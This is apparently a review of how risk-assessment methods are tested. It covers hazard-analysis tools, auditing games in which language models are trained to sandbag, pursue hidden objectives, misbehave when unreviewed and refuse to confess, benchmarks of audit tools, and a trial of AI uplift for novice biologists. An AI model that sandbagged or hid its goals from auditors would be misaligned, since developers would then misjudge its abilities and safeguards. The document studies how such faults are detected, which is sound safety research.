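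Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether the additional harms were likely or important. In a separate evaluation of the stories, a language model judged 89% of the sticky stories relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, and the researchers found some of the sticky stories too dramatic to relate to easily. A developer who adds the subject of a far-fetched story to the form has another category but may not have found a real hazard.

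The experiment also did not test whether the participants later built better systems. Two months later, the researchers sent a survey to 25 of them, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as collecting more diverse data or checking labels more strictly. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported little concrete action. These accounts are encouraging, but people who had acted may have been more likely to reply, and nobody inspected their products.

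### Farsight and RiskLens

Other tools show developers real incidents instead of invented ones. One of them, Farsight, is for people who build AI applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. According to Tang and colleagues, it compares a prompt with incident reports and retrieves those closest in meaning. It also generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can explore and edit. Nahar and colleagues warn that earlier evaluations of such tools did not control for participants' motivation. People who volunteer to test a responsible AI tool probably care about the subject already. In Nahar and colleagues' own experiment, the five participants who were already committed to responsible AI performed much the same whichever stories they saw.

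RiskLens, by Tang and colleagues, also recommends incidents, but it takes account of whether the product and the incident share features such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. Besides the uncontrolled study of 21 users, Tang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the recommendations themselves. For 50 products, they compared the five incidents that RiskLens ranked highest with the five that a simpler program chose by text similarity alone. That program retrieves incidents similarly to Farsight, but they did not test Farsight itself.

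GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judged which of two incidents was more relevant to the product without being told which program had chosen each one. It picked the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 pairs (86%). For an email marketing tool, for example, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. RiskLens did almost as well on products launched after the period its training data covered, winning 128 of 150 comparisons (85%).

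This result is somewhat circular, because GPT-4o had also identified the features of the products and incidents and scored the 50,000 pairs on which Tang and colleagues trained RiskLens. The system had therefore learned to predict its judge's preferences. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This makes it less likely that the model's preferences were merely idiosyncratic, though an independent expert would have been a better choice.

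An expanded version with 13 more features based on users' feedback won 91% of its comparisons with the text-similarity program. But the researchers had also used that feedback to revise the judging criteria, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Both results concern the relevance of the recommended incidents. To find out whether RiskLens helps people identify hazards, researchers would have to give some people its recommendations and others the simpler program's, then compare the hazards each group lists.

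### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can also perform the analysis themselves, though early results are now mainly of historical interest. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2024) used ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 to write FMEA tables and safety advice for six consumer products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers. Product safety professionals rated the output. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming possible failures and remedies than at the rest of the task. Some results contained errors, and the professionals found the advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. They rated only AI output, so the study does not show how a human analyst's work would have scored.

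Later researchers compared models with human experts more directly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), researchers had a model identify which hazards could lead to which losses in five systems from the STPA handbook, then compared its answers with the handbook's for 75 hazard-loss pairs. For a radiation therapy system, the model found every link in the handbook but also proposed many others. The researchers concluded that the model could find links the handbook's experts had missed. This makes precision hard to interpret, because some apparent false alarms were valid links missing from the handbook.

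*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared how human experts and five models from 2025 rated cybersecurity risks, which is a different task from finding them. The models were ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Scout. On average, they rated the risks 1.66 points lower than the experts did. The experts may have been too cautious, so the comparison cannot show whose ratings were more accurate.

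Earlier models seem to have been better at finding risks than at rating them. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites work in which language models were adequate at identifying hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment. It also cites Diemert and Weber's finding that 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses contained useful information, which is a low standard for a response to meet. Newer benchmarks such as *SAFARI* (2026), which covers industrial hazard analysis and risk assessment, could show whether the pattern persists. But a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a model could replace an engineer unless engineers attempt the same tasks.

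Many companies will probably use models to assist their analysts rather than replace them, and good results from a model alone do not guarantee good results from a person working with one. *The Competence Shadow* warns that AI assistance could leave systematic gaps that nobody notices until an incident occurs. For example, an analyst who starts from a model's list of 20 plausible hazards may stop looking for a twenty-first. The paper derives mathematical conditions under which assistance would not make an analysis worse, for four ways of dividing the work between people and AI. Experiments are needed to test whether real teams meet those conditions.

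Mbaka and Tuma have proposed a randomized experiment for the related task of checking a list of threats. Participants receive descriptions of two software systems and a list of possible threats, half of them real and half bogus. A random draw determines whether they also get a diagram of the system, advice from a language model, both or neither. The researchers count the real threats that participants accept and the bogus ones they reject, and ask them how useful the diagram and the advice seemed. They expect that people who trust the model's first answer may accept more bogus threats. They tested the design with 41 students and planned to use it with professionals. The language model they proposed to use, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but the design would work with a current one.

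### Ratings as a guide to performance

Five of these comparisons measured both opinions and results:

| Comparison | What users preferred | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees, FMEA and STPA | STPA over FMEA on applicability; otherwise no significant difference | Most requirements with STPA, fewest with fault trees |
| STRIDE variants, original | No significant difference | Higher recall per element |
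| STRIDE variants, replication | Per interaction | No significant difference |
| CORAS and SREP | CORAS | More effective on threats with CORAS, slightly more effective on requirements with SREP |
| CORAS and SecRAM | CORAS | No difference |

Users' preferences sometimes matched performance. They favoured CORAS over SREP and STPA over FMEA, and they also found more threats or reported more requirements with the methods they favoured. But their ratings did not reflect the large gap between STPA and fault trees or the difference in recall between the STRIDE variants. In two other comparisons, users clearly preferred one method, although researchers found no difference in performance. Ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether one method finds more hazards than another or whether the two are equally good.

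Lack of experience with the alternatives cannot fully explain this. The STRIDE students knew only one variant, but the Stuttgart students used all three techniques within about two weeks and still rated them much alike. They never learned which requirements they had missed. Ratings might be more informative if people first saw their results marked against a reference standard. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants that feedback before the questionnaire.

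These experiments are too small to show that ratings and performance are unrelated. Most participants were novices, and experienced analysts may be better judges of their tools. For now, a company choosing between two hazard-finding methods would learn more from having a few teams try each on a system with known hazards than from asking a larger number of users which they prefer.

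## Testing model audits with planted faults

Testing a method against known hazards is harder with language models, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a given model. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and use that fault as the reference standard. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed to study disease.

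### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, a red team trains some models to have a flaw, such as deliberately doing badly on certain tests, and prepares others without flaws as controls. A blue team receives all the models under neutral names and has a fixed number of hours to decide which are flawed. A referee enforces the rules and judges the answers.

The red team has to make the flaw hard to find, because even a poor audit would catch a flaw that the model reveals when asked. It therefore usually trains the model to behave normally in most situations and not to disclose the flaw. The red team must also prove that the flaw exists. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required each deliberately underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the red team supplied a secret cue, which ruled out models that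 had lost the ability to do the task well.

If the red team retrained only the faulty models, the blue team could win by detecting the retraining. Taylor and colleagues therefore let the red team train harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, into the sound models that served as controls. They also barred the blue team from comparing the unknown models with one another, to imitate an audit of a single model.

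*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit without controls can mislead. The researchers built five pairs of models. They built one model in each pair to misbehave, for example by leaving out an obvious danger, when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers, and the other to always behave well. They then tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, collecting 100 responses per model each time. They could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones by how often they misbehaved. An auditor who had tested only the faulty models might have counted every bad response as evidence of the hidden fault.

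### Error rates and base rates

Suppose a blue team examines five faulty models and five sound ones. It flags four of the faulty models and one of the sound ones. Its sensitivity (the share of faulty models it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound models it clears) are both 4/5, or 0.80.

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are both very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for each runs from about 0.28 to 0.99. To estimate each to within about 0.10, the researchers would need roughly 60 faulty models and 60 sound ones.

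Even if both figures were exactly right, most of the models that the audit flagged in practice could be sound. Half of the models in the test were faulty, but serious hidden flaws are probably much rarer among real models. If 2% of 1,000 real models are faulty, the audit gives these results:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Cleared | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

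Only 16 of the 212 flagged models, or about 7.5%, are faulty, compared with four of the five flagged in the test. The audit works as well as before, but there are now 49 sound models for every faulty one, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. The audit is still informative, because a flag raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 7.5% and a clearance lowers it to about 0.5%.

If sensitivity stays at 0.80, specificity would have to be about 0.984 for at least half of the flagged models to be faulty at this base rate. Researchers would have to run the audit on about 180 sound models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it is that specific.

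A company could instead audit the flagged models again. If the second audit had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 25% of the models that failed both would be faulty. But different tools can make the same mistake. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a sound model that overused double negatives raised suspicion in a program's analysis of its answers and also set off a detector that read its internal activity.

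### Two blinded auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then had four blinded teams investigate it. Three teams found the objective, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The result shows that auditors can discover a hidden objective without being told what it is, but not which kind of audit works best, because the teams differed in skill and luck as well as in their access to the model and its training data. A team that can search the training data may find clues that would never come up in conversation with the model. But if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. To isolate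 the effect of access, researchers would have to randomly assign several teams to each level. The game also included no sound models, so it can't be used to estimate specificity.

Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, did include controls in their study of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A company testing such a model could underestimate its dangerous abilities and release it with too few safeguards.

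The final game had two sandbagging models and three sound ones. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team gave these overall probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

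| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It flagged all three sound models and concluded that Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was the only one fit for release. In the second, it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple but missed Oak. Sensitivity was one in two both times, while specificity rose from zero to one in three. Taylor and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but five models are too few to establish that. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time. The team may also have exaggerated its probabilities, because it could win only by giving every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%.

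Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers added that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to outperform the reference, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for concealed ability.

The results also depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier practice game with five simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The controls in that game had no distracting quirks. An audit's specificity therefore depends on which sound models are included, and a red team can lower it by choosing stranger ones.

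After the final game, the researchers learned which models were which and tried more methods. Some looked promising, such as adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever is suppressing performance. The noise raised accuracy by an average factor of 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not.

Taylor and colleagues caution that such findings are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because people who know the answers can adjust a method until it gives the right ones. Suppose a worthless method ranks the five models at random. There are ten pairs of models, so the method has a 1 in 10 chance of putting the two sandbagging models at the top. If researchers try ten such methods, the chance that at least one separates the models perfectly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To guard against this, researchers would need to fix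 the method's settings and then test it on new models without knowing which were faulty.

The most useful result may be a way to remove sandbagging without first detecting it. Each sandbagging model recovered its full performance on a task after the researchers trained it on a single correct answer to that task. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a company that only wants to know what its models can do could train all of them this way without deciding which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may resist this training better than models that were made to sandbag.

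### Comparing tools on the same models

Human auditing games are slow, and a team cannot repeat one after learning the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built many more models to audit. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers at one company. For each behaviour, they made four models by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

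The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and 12 of them included one other tool. At the end of a run, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
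|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from set opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Each of these three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
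| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The ranking depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. The easiest group had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on this group. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on it. Nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the agent's success rate on the hardest group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Researchers who had tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that help little or not at all on harder targets.

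These success rates are analogous to sensitivity, but AuditBench has no equivalent of specificity because every model has a planted behaviour. Adding models without one would help only if the agent could also report that it had found nothing. The agent knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor who reported ten faults to a real company, at most one of them correctly, would be much less useful. The published rates also include 12 models that the researchers had used to refine the tools, which may favour the tools over plain chat.

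### The gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested some tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent.

The agent never tried the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why the version with a helper model did so much better. Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up on possible problems Petri had flagged. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent spotted models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it spotted excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

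The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to please the user and gave the wrong answer.

Results with one auditor may not apply to another, so a company choosing an audit tool should test it with the people or agents who will use it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, for example, that more capable agents may need less help. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025.

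### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Red teams usually plant a fault by briefly retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Faults that arise by accident may develop more gradually, alongside everything else the model learns. If narrow retraining leaves obvious traces, tools that detect those traces will do well in tests but badly in practice.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the way a fault is planted affects how easily audits find it. The researchers planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Auditing tools still found the same quirk far more easily in some models than in others. Models were often among the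 hardest to audit when the quirk had been mixed into part of their original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained fresh models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. An automated investigator looked for the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on the fresh models, compared with 41.1% on models with directly planted quirks. Both groups showed the quirk at similar rates, so weaker quirks alone do not explain the difference. The experiment used very small models and trivial quirks, and larger models with dangerous faults could behave differently.

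Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* criticises AuditBench's models and reports that planted faults often come with unrelated damage. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the fault was planted. Some models also repeated material from their training. Sheshadri and colleagues had instilled the models' behaviours by training them on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 responses from one group of models mentioned the system or its fictional maker, often when the question had nothing to do with AI.

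One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had used a new chat format, which probably accounted for the broken reasoning. The main AuditBench results came from a different set of models, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Another commenter found most of the evidence of damage weak, since a model trained to be poetic, for example, will naturally follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditing.

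The developer's reply deals with the reasoning failures but not with the leaked training material, which is the more serious problem for an audit test. Another group of researchers commented that they had built a tool to find such leaks, and that an auditor using it detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. They cautioned that the tool might not work as well in real audits, because a model that had developed a deceptive habit by itself would have no documents about the habit to repeat.

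Damage to a model may make its fault either easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained 163 medical models to have a bias concerning patients' race, age or sex, and measured how much of each model's original ability survived. They also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Its output revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the sex bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they suggest that researchers cannot correct for damage by subtracting a fixed amount from a tool's score.

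Researchers can instead reduce the damage by blending the retrained model with the original, as Wang and colleagues did. In one model with the age bias, they could undo a fifth of the change from retraining without weakening the bias, and the model's other abilities moved closer to the original's. Newer work has started to check for such damage. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tests sandbagging models for general ability and for the consistency of their preferences, a measure Arcadia Alignment had used. It reports general abilities close to the original model's.

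How realistic a planted fault needs to be depends on the purpose of the test. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes natural faults, which show how problems arise in ordinary training, from constructed faults, which imitate a feared system, and worst-case faults, which are meant to be harder to handle than any real fault. A worst-case fault can be unrealistic, because an audit that catches it should also catch easier ones. The post puts AuditBench in this category. That is doubtful given the leaks, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models with natural faults. A commenter on the post objected to relying on the worst-case argument, arguing that model organisms can show that a failure is possible but not that it is absent.

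*I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot, but I'm somewhat skeptical* argues that planted faults will tend to be more useful tests than natural faults in today's models, because future systems may know when someone is testing them and may actively scheme against their developers. A method that works on a current model because the model doesn't expect it could fail against a system that does. This is a good reason to keep planting faults, but it also means nobody can yet check how closely planted faults resemble the faults that matter most.

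Researchers can test a method on faults that already exist in a model as well as on planted ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models that withhold information because of censorship. Kane and colleagues tested their own method on both planted and natural behaviours. They retrain a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already has the behaviour to learn it faster. This worked on their five pairs and on seven AuditBench models, which they had selected because the planted behaviours showed clearly.

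Kane and colleagues then applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, a behaviour nobody had planted. After they retrained 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model's score for false claims was 64% of its score after full retraining. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. The method still requires an auditor to guess which behaviour to look for, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

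## Checking benchmark-based risk estimates with a randomised trial

An audit may reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but a company must still estimate how much that ability would help someone who wanted to misuse the model. Many risk assessments have based this estimate on benchmark scores. In biology, researchers have checked whether benchmark scores are a sound basis for such estimates by measuring what people could do in a laboratory with and without a model.

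### From test scores to laboratory skill

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported the common conclusion that such models could help scientists stop the spread of disease but could also help untrained people make biological weapons.

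That conclusion depends on more than the model's knowledge. At every stage of a long procedure, the novice has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. A benchmark tests only what the model knows, and may do so indirectly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, contrasts naming the capital of Laos from memory with picking it from four options. She also points out that a model that can find errors testers have inserted into a published laboratory method may still be unable to help a user work out why an experiment failed.

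Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model knows much less than an expert, it probably can't give a novice expert-level help. According to an essay by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), companies used to rely partly on low scores to rule out serious risk. They could no longer do this once models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks, because a model with a high score might help novices a lot or hardly at all.

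More realistic benchmarks solve part of the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous ordinary results are. But these tasks test AI agents, so they can't show what a novice would do with an agent's advice.

### How the trial worked

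In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that tested all the steps together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short, had at most about ten participants, or both.

The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

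Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone. They had a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to find out which equipment and materials they needed. The model group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off. Firewalls kept the other group from using any language model. Neither group could ask people outside the trial for help, but both could read forums and watch videos. The trial therefore measured what models add to ordinary online research, a more demanding comparison than no information.

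The trial had five tasks. Participants first practised handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together, the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

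Participants knew whether they had a language model, but the people who scored their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names and shuffled the groups' samples together before assessment. The researchers lowered the planned pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, because participants had received only small amounts of some materials. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. They reported both changes and made them before they knew who was in which group, so neither is a serious reason to doubt the result.

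### What the participants achieved

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. The figures for individual tasks below are from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Handling small volumes | 82% | 78% |
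| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The completion rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant (p = 0.76).

The best evidence that models helped was for growing cells. The success rate was 69% with models and 55% without, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models improved performance on this task. That is plausible but a little strong, because the significant comparison of success rates leaves out people who stopped attending, and the researchers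 tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model group. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because only people who complete one step can reach the next. Suppose 60 people in one group and 50 in the other start a task, and a fifth of those remaining drop out at each step. The first group will lead 48 to 40 after one step and 38 to 32 after two, only because more of its people started.

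Hong and colleagues also used a statistical method that accounts for the order of the steps. For each of the four tasks, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people progress further. The models may have mainly helped people get started, since people in the model group began the tasks more often and requested their first materials for DNA assembly sooner.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the analysis also used the better results for individual tasks. Pooling is a sensible way to use sparse data, but the researchers chose this analysis after they knew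 the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a significant primary outcome would have been.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group, who had no access to language models, became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models came to think that theirs had helped less than they first believed. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so a general loss of morale does not explain the change. Both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In METR's trial of software developers, people who used AI overestimated its benefit, but in this trial the people who had never had access were the most optimistic at the end. A survey of the internet group alone would have given a misleading picture of what the models could do for novices.

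### Why the result does not prove that models had no effect

With so few successes, chance had a large influence on the main result. Two more completions in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the comparison group's rate.

The sample needed to detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, shows how uncertain the comparison is. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320.

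The trial had about a quarter of that number. Its researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, but even this would have needed about 250 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference with 90% power. They assumed that 53% of people without models would succeed in growing cells, which was close to the actual 55%. But they also assumed that 58.5% would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did. Hong and colleagues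 suggest larger pilot studies to estimate such rates, or longer trials that let more people finish.

The trial still ruled out large effects. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's success rate. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not enable even a quarter of novices to complete this work in eight weeks.

### What forecasters expected

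A null result can be useful if people expected something else. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what they expected before the results were available.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and models |
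|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were furthest from the results, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the techniques are for beginners. The evidence that superforecasters are better at this kind of prediction is weak, though, because none of the tests between groups was significant. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p = 0.065 for the model group's success rate and p = 0.179 for the internet group's. Comparing superforecasters with both kinds of expert gave p = 0.239 and p = 0.727 respectively. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme forecasts may have obscured a difference between typical members of each group.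 Parry and colleagues also resampled their data and found the same order of medians in more than 75% of the samples. They call this order robust, but that seems too strong, because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one.

The ranking also depends on what counts as accuracy. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' figure is closer to the trial's pooled estimates of 1.3 to 1.4, so their main mistake may have been to overestimate what novices could do without help. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

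Similarly, for the whole sample, the forecasters' medians of 12% and 27% imply a gain of 15 percentage points. A simple 95% interval for the actual difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, so the trial rules out a gain that large. But the medians also imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters were wrong about how many novices would succeed, but may have been right about the relative advantage of having a model.

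Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

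This is a before-and-after comparison, so it does not isolate the trial's influence. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, which could explain both the lower median and the narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues could have separated the two influences by showing the other forecasts, without the trial results, to a random half of the sample.

The forecasters regarded trials like this as relevant to the risk. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They thought such a result unlikely in the near future. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

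### A computer-based study with a different result

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) also compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet, but all of its tasks could be done on a computer. The participants answered difficult questions or wrote code for eight biology benchmarks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from the same period as those in the Active Site trial. Average accuracy was about 5% without models and about 17% with them.

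The second group was about 3.4 times as accurate as the first. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The benefit is large by either measure, and if the study's assumptions hold, the interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes the possibility of no effect.

The design was less rigorous than Active Site's. Of the 57 participants, 47 had a scientific or technical background and typically did one coding or long problem-solving task each, with or without models. The other ten did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Most of the benchmarks therefore depended on only ten people, and fixed alternation protects less against bias than random assignment. Still, differences between the tasks would have to be very large to explain a threefold improvement.

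Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' results. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices with only the internet 5.1%. But the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favours the novices.

Even on computer-based tasks, people using models could score lower than a model working alone. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. More than four in five participants tried to verify the models' answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that some may have rejected good ones. Participants with models were also overconfident, averaging about 45% when they said they were 100% sure. Some of the gap between benchmark scores and human performance therefore appears before any laboratory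 work begins.

### How the setting changes the answer

A natural explanation for the two results is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. This is probably part of the answer, but it is not enough to explain why the relative benefit was so much smaller in the laboratory. Suppose success requires a sound plan and then competent handwork:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out.

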